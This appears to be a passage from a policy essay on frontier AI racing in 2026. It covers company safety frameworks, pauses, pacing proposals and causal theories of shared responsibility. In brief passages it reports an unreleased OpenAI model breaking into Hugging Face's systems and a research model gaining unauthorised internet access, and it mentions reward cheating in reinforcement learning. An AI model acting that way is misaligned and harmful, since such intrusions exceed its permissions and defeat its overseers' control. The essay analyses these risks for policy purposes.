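| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
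| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that its own risks are contained | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their safety |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in that case, because its second commitment applies only if all competitors are careful, yet this is where the race models predict the most danger. Anthropic's promise to wait in a close race therefore depends on others' restraint, much as the strategies that sustain pacing do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The difference is that a careless competitor loses little when Anthropic's commitment lapses.

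Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix does not cover. It had clarified in April that it remained free to pause in such situations. A company with this freedom may well pause, but its rivals cannot base their plans on a pause it has not promised.

Anthropic also kept some checks on arguments from marginal risk. If it judges that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and relies partly on rivals' models to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs in its Risk Report. It must also explain how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, must approve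 the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy.

In the July version, Anthropic also chose a baseline for measuring speed. A model can count as highly capable if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress, to about double the earlier rate. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI tools, but holds steady with them. AI has then doubled the speed compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating further. That choice makes sense for detecting runaway improvement, which is the threshold's purpose, but it would miss a case in which AI had already brought dangerous capabilities years closer.

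### OpenAI's fixed threshold and unfinished rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and another, Astra, seemed close to the framework's highest level of danger in cybersecurity.

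According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached that level, called Critical, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The 2025 framework defines Critical cyber capability by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, so rivals' progress cannot change the threshold. The competitor clause could still have affected how strong the safeguards had to be, since it covers Critical systems as well as High ones.

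Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its use of safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. It can fail in the same way as a marginal-risk limit if "safe enough" means no worse than a rival. Whether OpenAI's safety cases fail this way will depend on how it words the standard of proof and whether it keeps the 2025 clause.

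### Fixed baselines, total caps and disclosure

A fixed baseline stops a company from treating last month's release as normal, but it limits only the company that uses it. If ten companies may each add 2 attacks a year to the original 20, the total can still reach 40. A comparison with 2023 also shows only how far the danger has risen, not whether withholding a model today would prevent any attacks. Companies could report both figures for every model, for example, that a release adds 2 attacks to today's total, which is already 14 above the pre-AI level. Alaga and Chen make the more modest request that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about what affects the risk. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

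A cap on total risk would address the problem most directly, but it is much harder to run. Someone has to measure the total, and companies turned to marginal risk partly to avoid doing that. Someone also has to decide who may use the remaining allowance. Suppose the cap is 30 attacks, the total is 29, and two companies each have a model that would add 1. If the first to release gets the remaining allowance, both companies have a new reason to hurry. To prevent this, a regulator would have to divide the allowance in advance or make companies reduce existing risks before adding new ones, since no developer can impose either rule on the others. Anthropic recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

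Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt, and OpenAI's clause already requires it. If companies announce each reduction in safeguards, officials and researchers can more easily detect a slow rise in risk by adding up changes they would otherwise miss. But disclosure could make a sudden fall in safeguards worse, because a company that wants to lower its own must first confirm that a rival's are weak, and the rival's public announcement would prove it. Companies could reduce this danger by telling a regulator privately and waiting, say, 60 days before making the change, but that would help only if the regulator had the power to stop them.

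According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to let companies compare themselves with open models when deciding how well to protect their model weights. It is less clear whether they may do so when deciding how to prevent a model from causing harm. If European regulators banned that second comparison, a developer selling models in the EU could no longer cite a rival's weak safeguards to justify its own.

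## Decisions to scale, to use models in research, and to pause

Rules about rivals' safeguards start to matter when a company has a dangerous model or soon will. By then it has bought the computing power to train that model, and its previous model may have done part of the research. Companies used to reveal little about these decisions, but several internal numbers came out in 2026 because Anthropic sold shares to the public and the leading laboratories argued openly about slowing down.

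### Bills that the next model has to pay

A company signs contracts for chips and data centres before it knows how good its next models will be. If its current models don't earn enough to cover the bills, it needs better ones to sell. Training those takes more computing power, so the company has to sign more contracts.

Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing of 2 November. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) compared this with revenue of $17 billion for the quarter. The total, which covers multiple years, equals about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. If the payments were spread evenly over ten years, they would come to $89.5 billion a year, compared with $68 billion in annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic may well be able to pay,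 since its revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, but its revenue would have to keep growing.

The commitments do not oblige Anthropic to train any particular model, and it could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research. But an ageing model has to compete with rivals' newer ones, so a company that stopped improving its products would find its bills harder to pay. The flotation on 19 November raised $81 billion, about a tenth of what Anthropic has promised to spend, and brought in shareholders who expect growth. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had warned them in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". All this shows how expensive a long pause would be for a company that had planned on growth, though it does not prove that a contract has ever changed the date of a training run.

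### A model that works on its successor

Using models in research can create a similar feedback loop. A company's newest model writes code and runs experiments, which speeds up the research, so the next model arrives sooner and is better at the same work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

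That percentage measures who led the work, not how much faster it went. If 26 per cent of a project took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, the project would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be smaller, because someone has to check Claude's work, or larger, because staff also use Claude in the work they lead themselves.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) adds that about 80 per cent of the acceleration could be due to greater use of AI in research. If that is right, Anthropic would have sped up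 by only about a fifth without the greater use of AI.

The share due to AI is the weaker of METR's two estimates. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread still running in late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's rate of improvement also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were not good enough then to explain the doubling. Each laboratory has had one doubling, so Anthropic's may have come from the same change in training method, made a year later.

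If the loop is real, a company can withhold a model from the public without slowing the race. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and uses it in research that will produce a successor in six months. The same research would take eight months with the older model. Releasing the January model to customers doesn't directly change when the successor is ready in July. Withholding it may still slow the race indirectly, because the company loses revenue and rivals have less to react to. But rivals who can't see the model also can't respond if the company is pulling ahead, and this makes pacing hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

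Now suppose the laboratory also bars the January model from research for two months. The older model gets a quarter of the work done in that time. The remaining three quarters take four and a half months with the January model, so the successor arrives after six and a half months instead of six. The two-month wait delays the successor by only half a month because research continues during the wait, at the older model's slower pace.

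### What OpenAI's loss curve measures

A language model's first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token. Perplexity measures how well it has learned this. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss, and lower is better.

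On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. An upgrade to a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*), and OpenAI may not be testing for them.

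In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Loss falling seven times as fast does not mean that research is moving seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year, and the fit places models by release date, so a company that started releasing finished models sooner would also produce a steeper line. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied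 two years of accumulated human research at once. In that case, the line should flatten once the accumulated research has been used. If AI-assisted research is responsible, the line should stay steep or get steeper. Another year of figures would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Whatever caused the fall in loss, the decisions behind it would not appear in a list of product launches. A pause also achieves more when loss is falling quickly, because each month without training prevents more progress.

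### Three times a laboratory stopped

Decisions to scale are easier to reverse than releases of open weights, at least in principle, because a company can switch off a training run. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. Axios reported the first pause in August, and OpenAI described the second in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Amodei (2026) announced a delay at Anthropic on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

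| | OpenAI, announced 18 August | OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks |
| Background | The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed four weeks earlier | A research model had gained limited internet access | A higher standard for security and alignment; no incident |
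| What continued | Other training | Product launches, including a cheaper model on 22 September | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |

OpenAI's September pause was broader than the one in August and ended with changes to how the company trains its models. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

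These pauses show that a leading company can stop because of a particular fault while its rivals carry on, and start again once it has dealt with it. They are poor evidence about whether it would stop for longer, or over a danger it could not trace to one cause. There is also little sign that rivals took advantage of the pauses. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days into the September pause, but that was 60 days after Opus 5, close to its usual interval between releases.

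Anthropic's delay is a different kind of test because no incident forced it. Its policy did not clearly require a pause either, since in February the company had dropped its earlier promise to pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if security and alignment had not improved enough by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

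The company also held back finished models. It paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that it had also postponed the full internal deployment of one. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei calls such delays costly.

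Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when training starts. It still believes that the company moved something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Outside evaluators with access to the company's schedules could check the dates. Anthropic began working with such evaluators in the autumn, although Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the evaluators have not received all the access that the laboratories promised.

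Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares that same day, so the rise may at least partly reflect their purchases rather than investors' reaction to the delay.

### Six weeks that buy two or three days

The AI Futures Project, whose example supplied the 18-month race in Gan's model, used its own simulation of AI progress to test the delay, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while research and development continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Outcomes in such a model vary widely, and Lifland thinks this median is slightly too low.

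The result seems to conflict with Amodei's "very substantial" because the two men are measuring different things. Customers may get the next Claude six weeks late. During those weeks Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with existing models, so the January run can start from better methods than a November run would have. Amodei accepts that smaller-scale research will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. The delay is therefore a real commercial sacrifice that may hardly change when the danger arrives. It could still reduce the danger if the better security prevents a theft of the weights or the alignment work succeeds, but the simulated date doesn't reflect either possibility.

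Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a government agency extend the wait.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
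|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so the rough agreement between their results is not independent confirmation. Both calculations apply the wait to each successive model, and the losses add up, so a repeated short wait has more effect than a single six-week delay to pretraining. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, assumptions he calls generous.

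The waits still fall well short of Amodei's aim. In September he had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from the most dangerous systems. If all research stopped during each wait, six waits would add 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter because research continues with the previous model. Another weakness is that Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety research.

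### Asking to slow down together

A company that doubts that stopping alone would help can ask for a rule that applies to every company. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the means of slowing automated AI development. It did not ask anyone to slow development yet, but said society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). OpenAI endorsed the letter, and in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

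By September Amodei thought that point had come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, joint limits on speed among democratic governments and their industries, and coordination with China. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him, and Altman also agreed to admit evaluators. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

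The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed on 29 September, encouraged outside evaluation across the industry but left the companies to police themselves and set no limit on speed. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei therefore asked Congress for binding rules. Besides the waiting period, he wants risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a power to block models that pass a capability threshold before safety has caught up. He conceded that leading the industry, which he thinks lets Anthropic raise others' standards, "also accelerates the field".

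OpenAI's proposal is more specific about what to limit. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a level of loss, combined with other measurements, that none will pass until they can monitor AI behaviour well enough. A common limit of this kind would bind models in internal use as well as products. But loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this makes it a poor limit by itself. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures behind the objection, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

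| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. It would also have given companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Gerard Smith had warned Nixon of the same effect in arms control. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit. All three would still welcome a loss limit as part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan also prefers a combination, including tests of finished models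 and a wait before internal use.

So far, rivals have copied each other's openness more readily than each other's delays. OpenAI followed Anthropic in letting evaluators in. OpenAI also published its loss curve, although Pachocki knew this would show competitors where it stood, and Kaplan published Anthropic's in return twelve days later. But within hours of Anthropic announcing its training delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass people rather than a delay of their own. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), but these launches cannot be a response to Anthropic's announcement, which came on 30 November. It is too early to know whether anyone will match the delay or exploit it.

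Agreements between competitors to slow down also carry a legal risk. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that the plaintiffs treated the executives' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement. Competition law is partly meant to stop companies from jointly holding back products that customers want, and a pacing agreement can look like that to a subscriber. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A limit set by Congress would avoid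 much of the legal risk, since the companies would be obeying a law instead of agreeing with one another.

### Incumbents and China

A law might also protect the companies that asked for it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy", as Albergotti (2025) recounts in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Albergotti thought that Clark and Amodei sincerely believed in the danger, but a company can sincerely want a rule that also shuts out its competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video startup Argil, made that argument about Amodei's second essay, saying that established companies would help write the rules and newcomers could not afford the lawyers.

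Amodei would exempt smaller companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A startup would then face the rules only as it became a serious rival, which partly answers Le Pogam's objection. How much the rules would still favour incumbents depends on which ones Congress chose. Suppose compliance cost $50 million a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a company that earns $100 million. A capability limit would help newcomers at first, because it would hold back the leader while everyone else caught up. It would protect incumbents only later, when a newcomer reached the limit and could not pass it.

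Competition with China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI that can do most office work by three and a half to five months. That would use up 30 to 80 per cent of such a lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might not, since some of their progress depends on American chips and on learning from American models. Amodei wants stricter export controls to preserve the gap. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is large enough to make the objection about China fairly weak.

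Lifland, by contrast, would pause research at once and try to negotiate an agreement with China. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far more than any American lead could cover. Neither government has shown much interest in an agreement. China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither government could use it to check whether the other had slowed down.

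## Why causes are hard to assign in a race

A company that declines to pause alone often argues that its rivals would carry on anyway, so its own work makes little difference. This argument relies on the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Courts use the test routinely, and it works well when one act is decisive. It fails under overdetermination, when several acts were each enough to produce the outcome, because removing any one of them changes nothing. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives the example of a forest in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Either would have burned the forest down, so the but-for test counts neither as a cause of the fire.

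Suppose two AI companies, A and B, have each finished a model with the same dangerous ability. A releases its model on 1 March and B, as it had always planned, releases its own on 8 March. By the end of the month anyone can use the ability, but that would also be true if only one of the companies had held back its model.

### What a third developer adds

David Krueger, the critic of marginal-risk limits, at first reasoned that with three to ten frontier developers, each should account for roughly a third to a tenth of the total risk. A reader replied with an example in which the figure is far smaller. Each developer has an 80 per cent chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and a 10 per cent chance of having aligned it well enough that it won't. Whoever builds such a system first settles the outcome, because an aligned one would prevent later disasters. With *n* developers, the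 probability that nobody succeeds is 0.2^*n*, so the probability of catastrophe is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2^*n*)

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Percentage points added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 |

Each of the three developers can truthfully claim to add only 2.88 percentage points of risk, because the other two alone would produce a risk of 86.4 per cent. The three claims add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk of 89.28 per cent. Yet all of that risk would disappear if all three stopped.

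The gap is large because each developer is likely to succeed. If each had a 1 per cent chance of building the system instead of 80, the three claims would cover 99 per cent of the total risk.

The example also assumes that the developers' chances of success are independent. Krueger, who accepted the correction, pointed out that the developers all use similar technology. If they were certain to succeed or fail together, the risk would be 72 per cent with one developer or with three, and each of the three would add nothing to the risk from the other two. The calculation leaves out any effect the third developer has on the others. If its arrival makes them hurry and take less care, it adds more than 2.88 percentage points to the risk.

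The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation, gives shares that add up to the total. Each developer's share is the average risk it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the developers could join one at a time. Three developers can join in six orders, and each comes first in two of them, second in two and last in two, so its share is (72 + 14.4 + 2.88)/3, or 29.76 points.

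This procedure is useful when the developers differ, since the total for identical developers could just be divided by three. If one developer had a 20 per cent chance of success and the other two still had 80 per cent, the total would be 87.12 per cent. The weaker developer's share would be 7.44 percentage points, and the other two would each have 39.84.

A developer's Shapley share does not predict how much the risk would fall if that developer alone stopped. A developer with a share of 29.76 points lowers the risk by only 2.88 points if it stops alone. An official dividing the cost of a compensation fund might want the shares. A board deciding whether to stop alone needs the 2.88 figure, and a government that could stop all three developers should look at the sum of the three shares.

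### Removing two causes in either order

The order of removal also matters when the causes are incentives rather than companies. In Gan's model of three labs, two things make racing faster than a common rule would allow. The market rewards whoever is early, and each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds. Removing one or both gives these results:

| What remains | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
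|---|---|---|
| Both incentives | 50% | 75% |
| Only the undercounting of hazard | 0.33% | 12% |
| Only the reward for being early | 3.1% | 33% |
| Neither | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the risk. If the reward for being early is removed before the undercounting, the risk falls by 63 points, so the reward accounts for 91 per cent of the added risk. If the undercounting is removed first, the risk falls by 42 points, and the reward accounts for the remaining 27, or 39 per cent. The reward's Shapley share is the average of these two percentages, 65 per cent.

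Removing each incentive on its own cuts the risk by 63 and 42 points, which add up to far more than the total of 69. The developers' separate contributions added up to far less than the total. This is because one developer can take another's place, while the two incentives strengthen each other. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard acts as though every gain from speed were three times as large, including its better chance of winning the market.

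Each cause's share of the extra danger also depends on how risky the race is. When Gan sets the risk of racing at 25 per cent instead of 75, the reward accounts for 69 per cent of the extra danger if it is removed first, 20 per cent if it is removed second and 44 per cent on average. Anyone who blames most of the danger on the contest for the market therefore needs to state both the order of removal and the level of risk. The effect of removing each cause on its own is more useful for choosing a policy than any division of the total danger among the causes.

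### Three repairs to the but-for test

In *Causation in Tort Law*, the legal scholar Wright (1985) developed a test that counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of a sufficient set, meaning a set of events that all happened and were together enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without the act. If a match and a lightning strike were each enough to start a fire, both caused it under this test. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called this the most successful and influential recent work in its area. According to Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, the but-for test is a special case of Wright's test that works only when the outcome is not overdetermined.

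The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl take a different approach in *Causes and Explanations*. They describe a situation with variables and equations, such as "the public has the ability if A launches or B launches". An analyst then asks whether the outcome would depend on A's launch if certain other facts were different. If B had stayed out, the public would have the ability only if A launched, so A's launch is a cause. Further conditions restrict which facts the analyst may change.

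Halpern (2015) tightened those conditions in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The analyst may hold other facts fixed as they actually were, but may not change them. Since B did launch, A's launch no longer counts as a cause by itself. The two launches together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

These definitions give yes-or-no answers. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. In an election won 6–5, every winning vote is decisive, so each has a degree of 1. In one won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each has a degree of 1/6. With two launches, only one other fact would have to change, so each company's degree is 1/2.

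So far B has launched as it always planned. Suppose instead that B launched only because A did. The dates are the same, but some of the answers change:

| Test for causing the public to have the ability on 31 March | B would have launched anyway | B launched only because A did |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither launch | A's launch |
| Necessary part of a sufficient set | Both launches | Both launches |
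| Halpern and Pearl | Both launches | Both launches |
| Halpern's 2015 version | Only the two together | A's launch |
| Degree of responsibility | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1, B 1/2 |

An outsider who knows only the dates cannot tell which column applies. Wright's test avoids this difficulty because its result doesn't depend on B's plans. For the same reason, it can't show whether A prompted B to act, which is often what people want to know about a race.

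Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares of the harm. The eleven winning voters' degrees add up to almost 2, and those of the six in the close election add up to 6. Halpern calls the measure naive and suggests alternatives, such as halving the degree for each change needed to make a vote decisive, which would give each of the eleven voters 1/32. Experiments suggest that people judge responsibility roughly this way, though they also seem to consider how many different changes would make an act decisive.

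### When one cause gets there before another

A week's lead can matter a lot if someone uses the model during that week. Suppose a criminal carries out an attack with A's model on 5 March, but would otherwise have carried it out with B's on 12 March. Philosophers call this preemption, and illustrate it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, with Suzy's rock breaking it a moment before Billy's would have.

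Under the but-for test, A's launch did not cause an attack in March, because one would have happened anyway. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, A's launch was a cause and B's was not. The analyst holds fixed the fact that the criminal never used B's model, removes A's launch, and finds that the attack no longer happens. This works only if the equations include a variable for which model the criminal used, because otherwise they don't distinguish the two launches.

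Wright's test works less well here, because B's launch and a determined criminal also seem enough for an attack in March. In a similar case he discussed, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Wright answered that the poison could be a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern agrees that this condition is critical but objects that the test gives no reason to include it in the set of sufficient conditions. Anyone who drinks the poison will be dead soon, whether or not someone shoots her first, so the set already looks sufficient without that condition.

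The disagreement is partly about what "sufficient" means. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, stated a version of Wright's test in equations and gave conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition of causation. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, combined Wright's test with a weaker version of the requirement that a cause make a difference.

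Even with an agreed definition, whether something counts as a cause depends on which options the analyst includes. Halpern discusses another of Wright's cases, in which one factory discharges 15 units of waste, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to injure someone. If the larger polluter could discharge only 15 units or none, the smaller one is not a cause, because its 13 units make no difference to whether anyone is injured in either case. If the larger polluter could have discharged 4, the smaller one is a cause, because its 13 units would raise the total from a harmless 4 to a harmful 17. Similarly, whether a small company's release counts as a cause may depend on whether its larger rival could have released to fewer users.

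### Five mines, a bus and a pandemic

Courts have had to decide such cases even though philosophers disagree about them. Williams and colleagues compare AI companies to five asbestos mines that employed the same worker over his career. Exposure at any two was enough to cause his cancer. Each mine could argue that its precautions would have changed nothing, because the other four also failed to protect him. Some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. Each mine is a cause under Wright's test, because it forms a sufficient set with any one of the others. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/4, because three other mines would have had to protect him for its failure to be decisive.

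A leading British case, *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), concerned whether insurance policies covered businesses' losses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some policies covered losses from a disease that occurred within a set distance of the premises. Insurers argued that the government would have imposed its national restrictions even without the cases within that distance. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument and treated each case of the disease as a cause of the restrictions, although no single case was necessary or sufficient for them.

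*The law of causation* recounts an example by the legal scholar Jane Stapleton that the judges drew on. Twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen would have been enough. No single push was necessary, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody caused the fall. The parallel with AI is limited because the court was deciding what insurers had agreed to cover, not whether anyone had done wrong.

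Sometimes only one of several companies caused an injury and nobody can find out which. Wright and Puppe cite *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), in which a New York court made manufacturers of DES, a drug given to pregnant women, pay damages in proportion to their market shares. A manufacturer that had sold the drug for use in pregnancy was liable even if it could prove that its own pills had not injured the plaintiff. A court could face a similar problem if a criminal used one of several open-weight models and destroyed the records.

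Some lawyers think courts have moved too far from the but-for test. Weigand (2019), in *The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, warns that reasoning from sets of causes lets a court treat a defendant's conduct as a cause even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. A single mine in the asbestos example was neither. The worry is stronger for a race, because a set of causes sufficient to produce a new AI model could include chip suppliers, investors and thousands of engineers. But returning to the but-for test would leave the asbestos worker with nobody to sue.

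A company that helps cause an injury is not automatically liable for it. According to Wright and Puppe, the law usually excuses a defendant if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway through something for which nobody was responsible. Two careless companies therefore could not excuse themselves by blaming each other. It is less clear whether the excuse would apply if a rival's release was careful and lawful.

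### When the harm is an earlier date

The fire, the cancer and the attack either happened or didn't, but a launch that speeds up a race may only bring forward something that would have happened later. Such a launch can still be harmful. David killed Pamela even though she had only minutes to live, because he brought about her death at that moment. But by this reasoning, a company that brings a capability forward by an hour is as much a cause of its arrival as one that brings it forward by ten years. Both companies get the same result on a yes-or-no test, so the answer must also include the size of the acceleration.

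Accelerations can be divided in the same way as risks. Take again the two laboratories due to reach a capability on 1 March and 8 March unless they hold off for a year. Together they bring the capability forward by 365 days. If the other laboratory proceeds, the faster one adds seven days to the acceleration and the slower one adds none. If the other holds off, the faster one adds 365 days and the slower one adds 358. Averaging the two cases gives Shapley shares of (365 + 7)/2 = 186 days for the faster laboratory and (358 + 0)/2 = 179 days for the slower.

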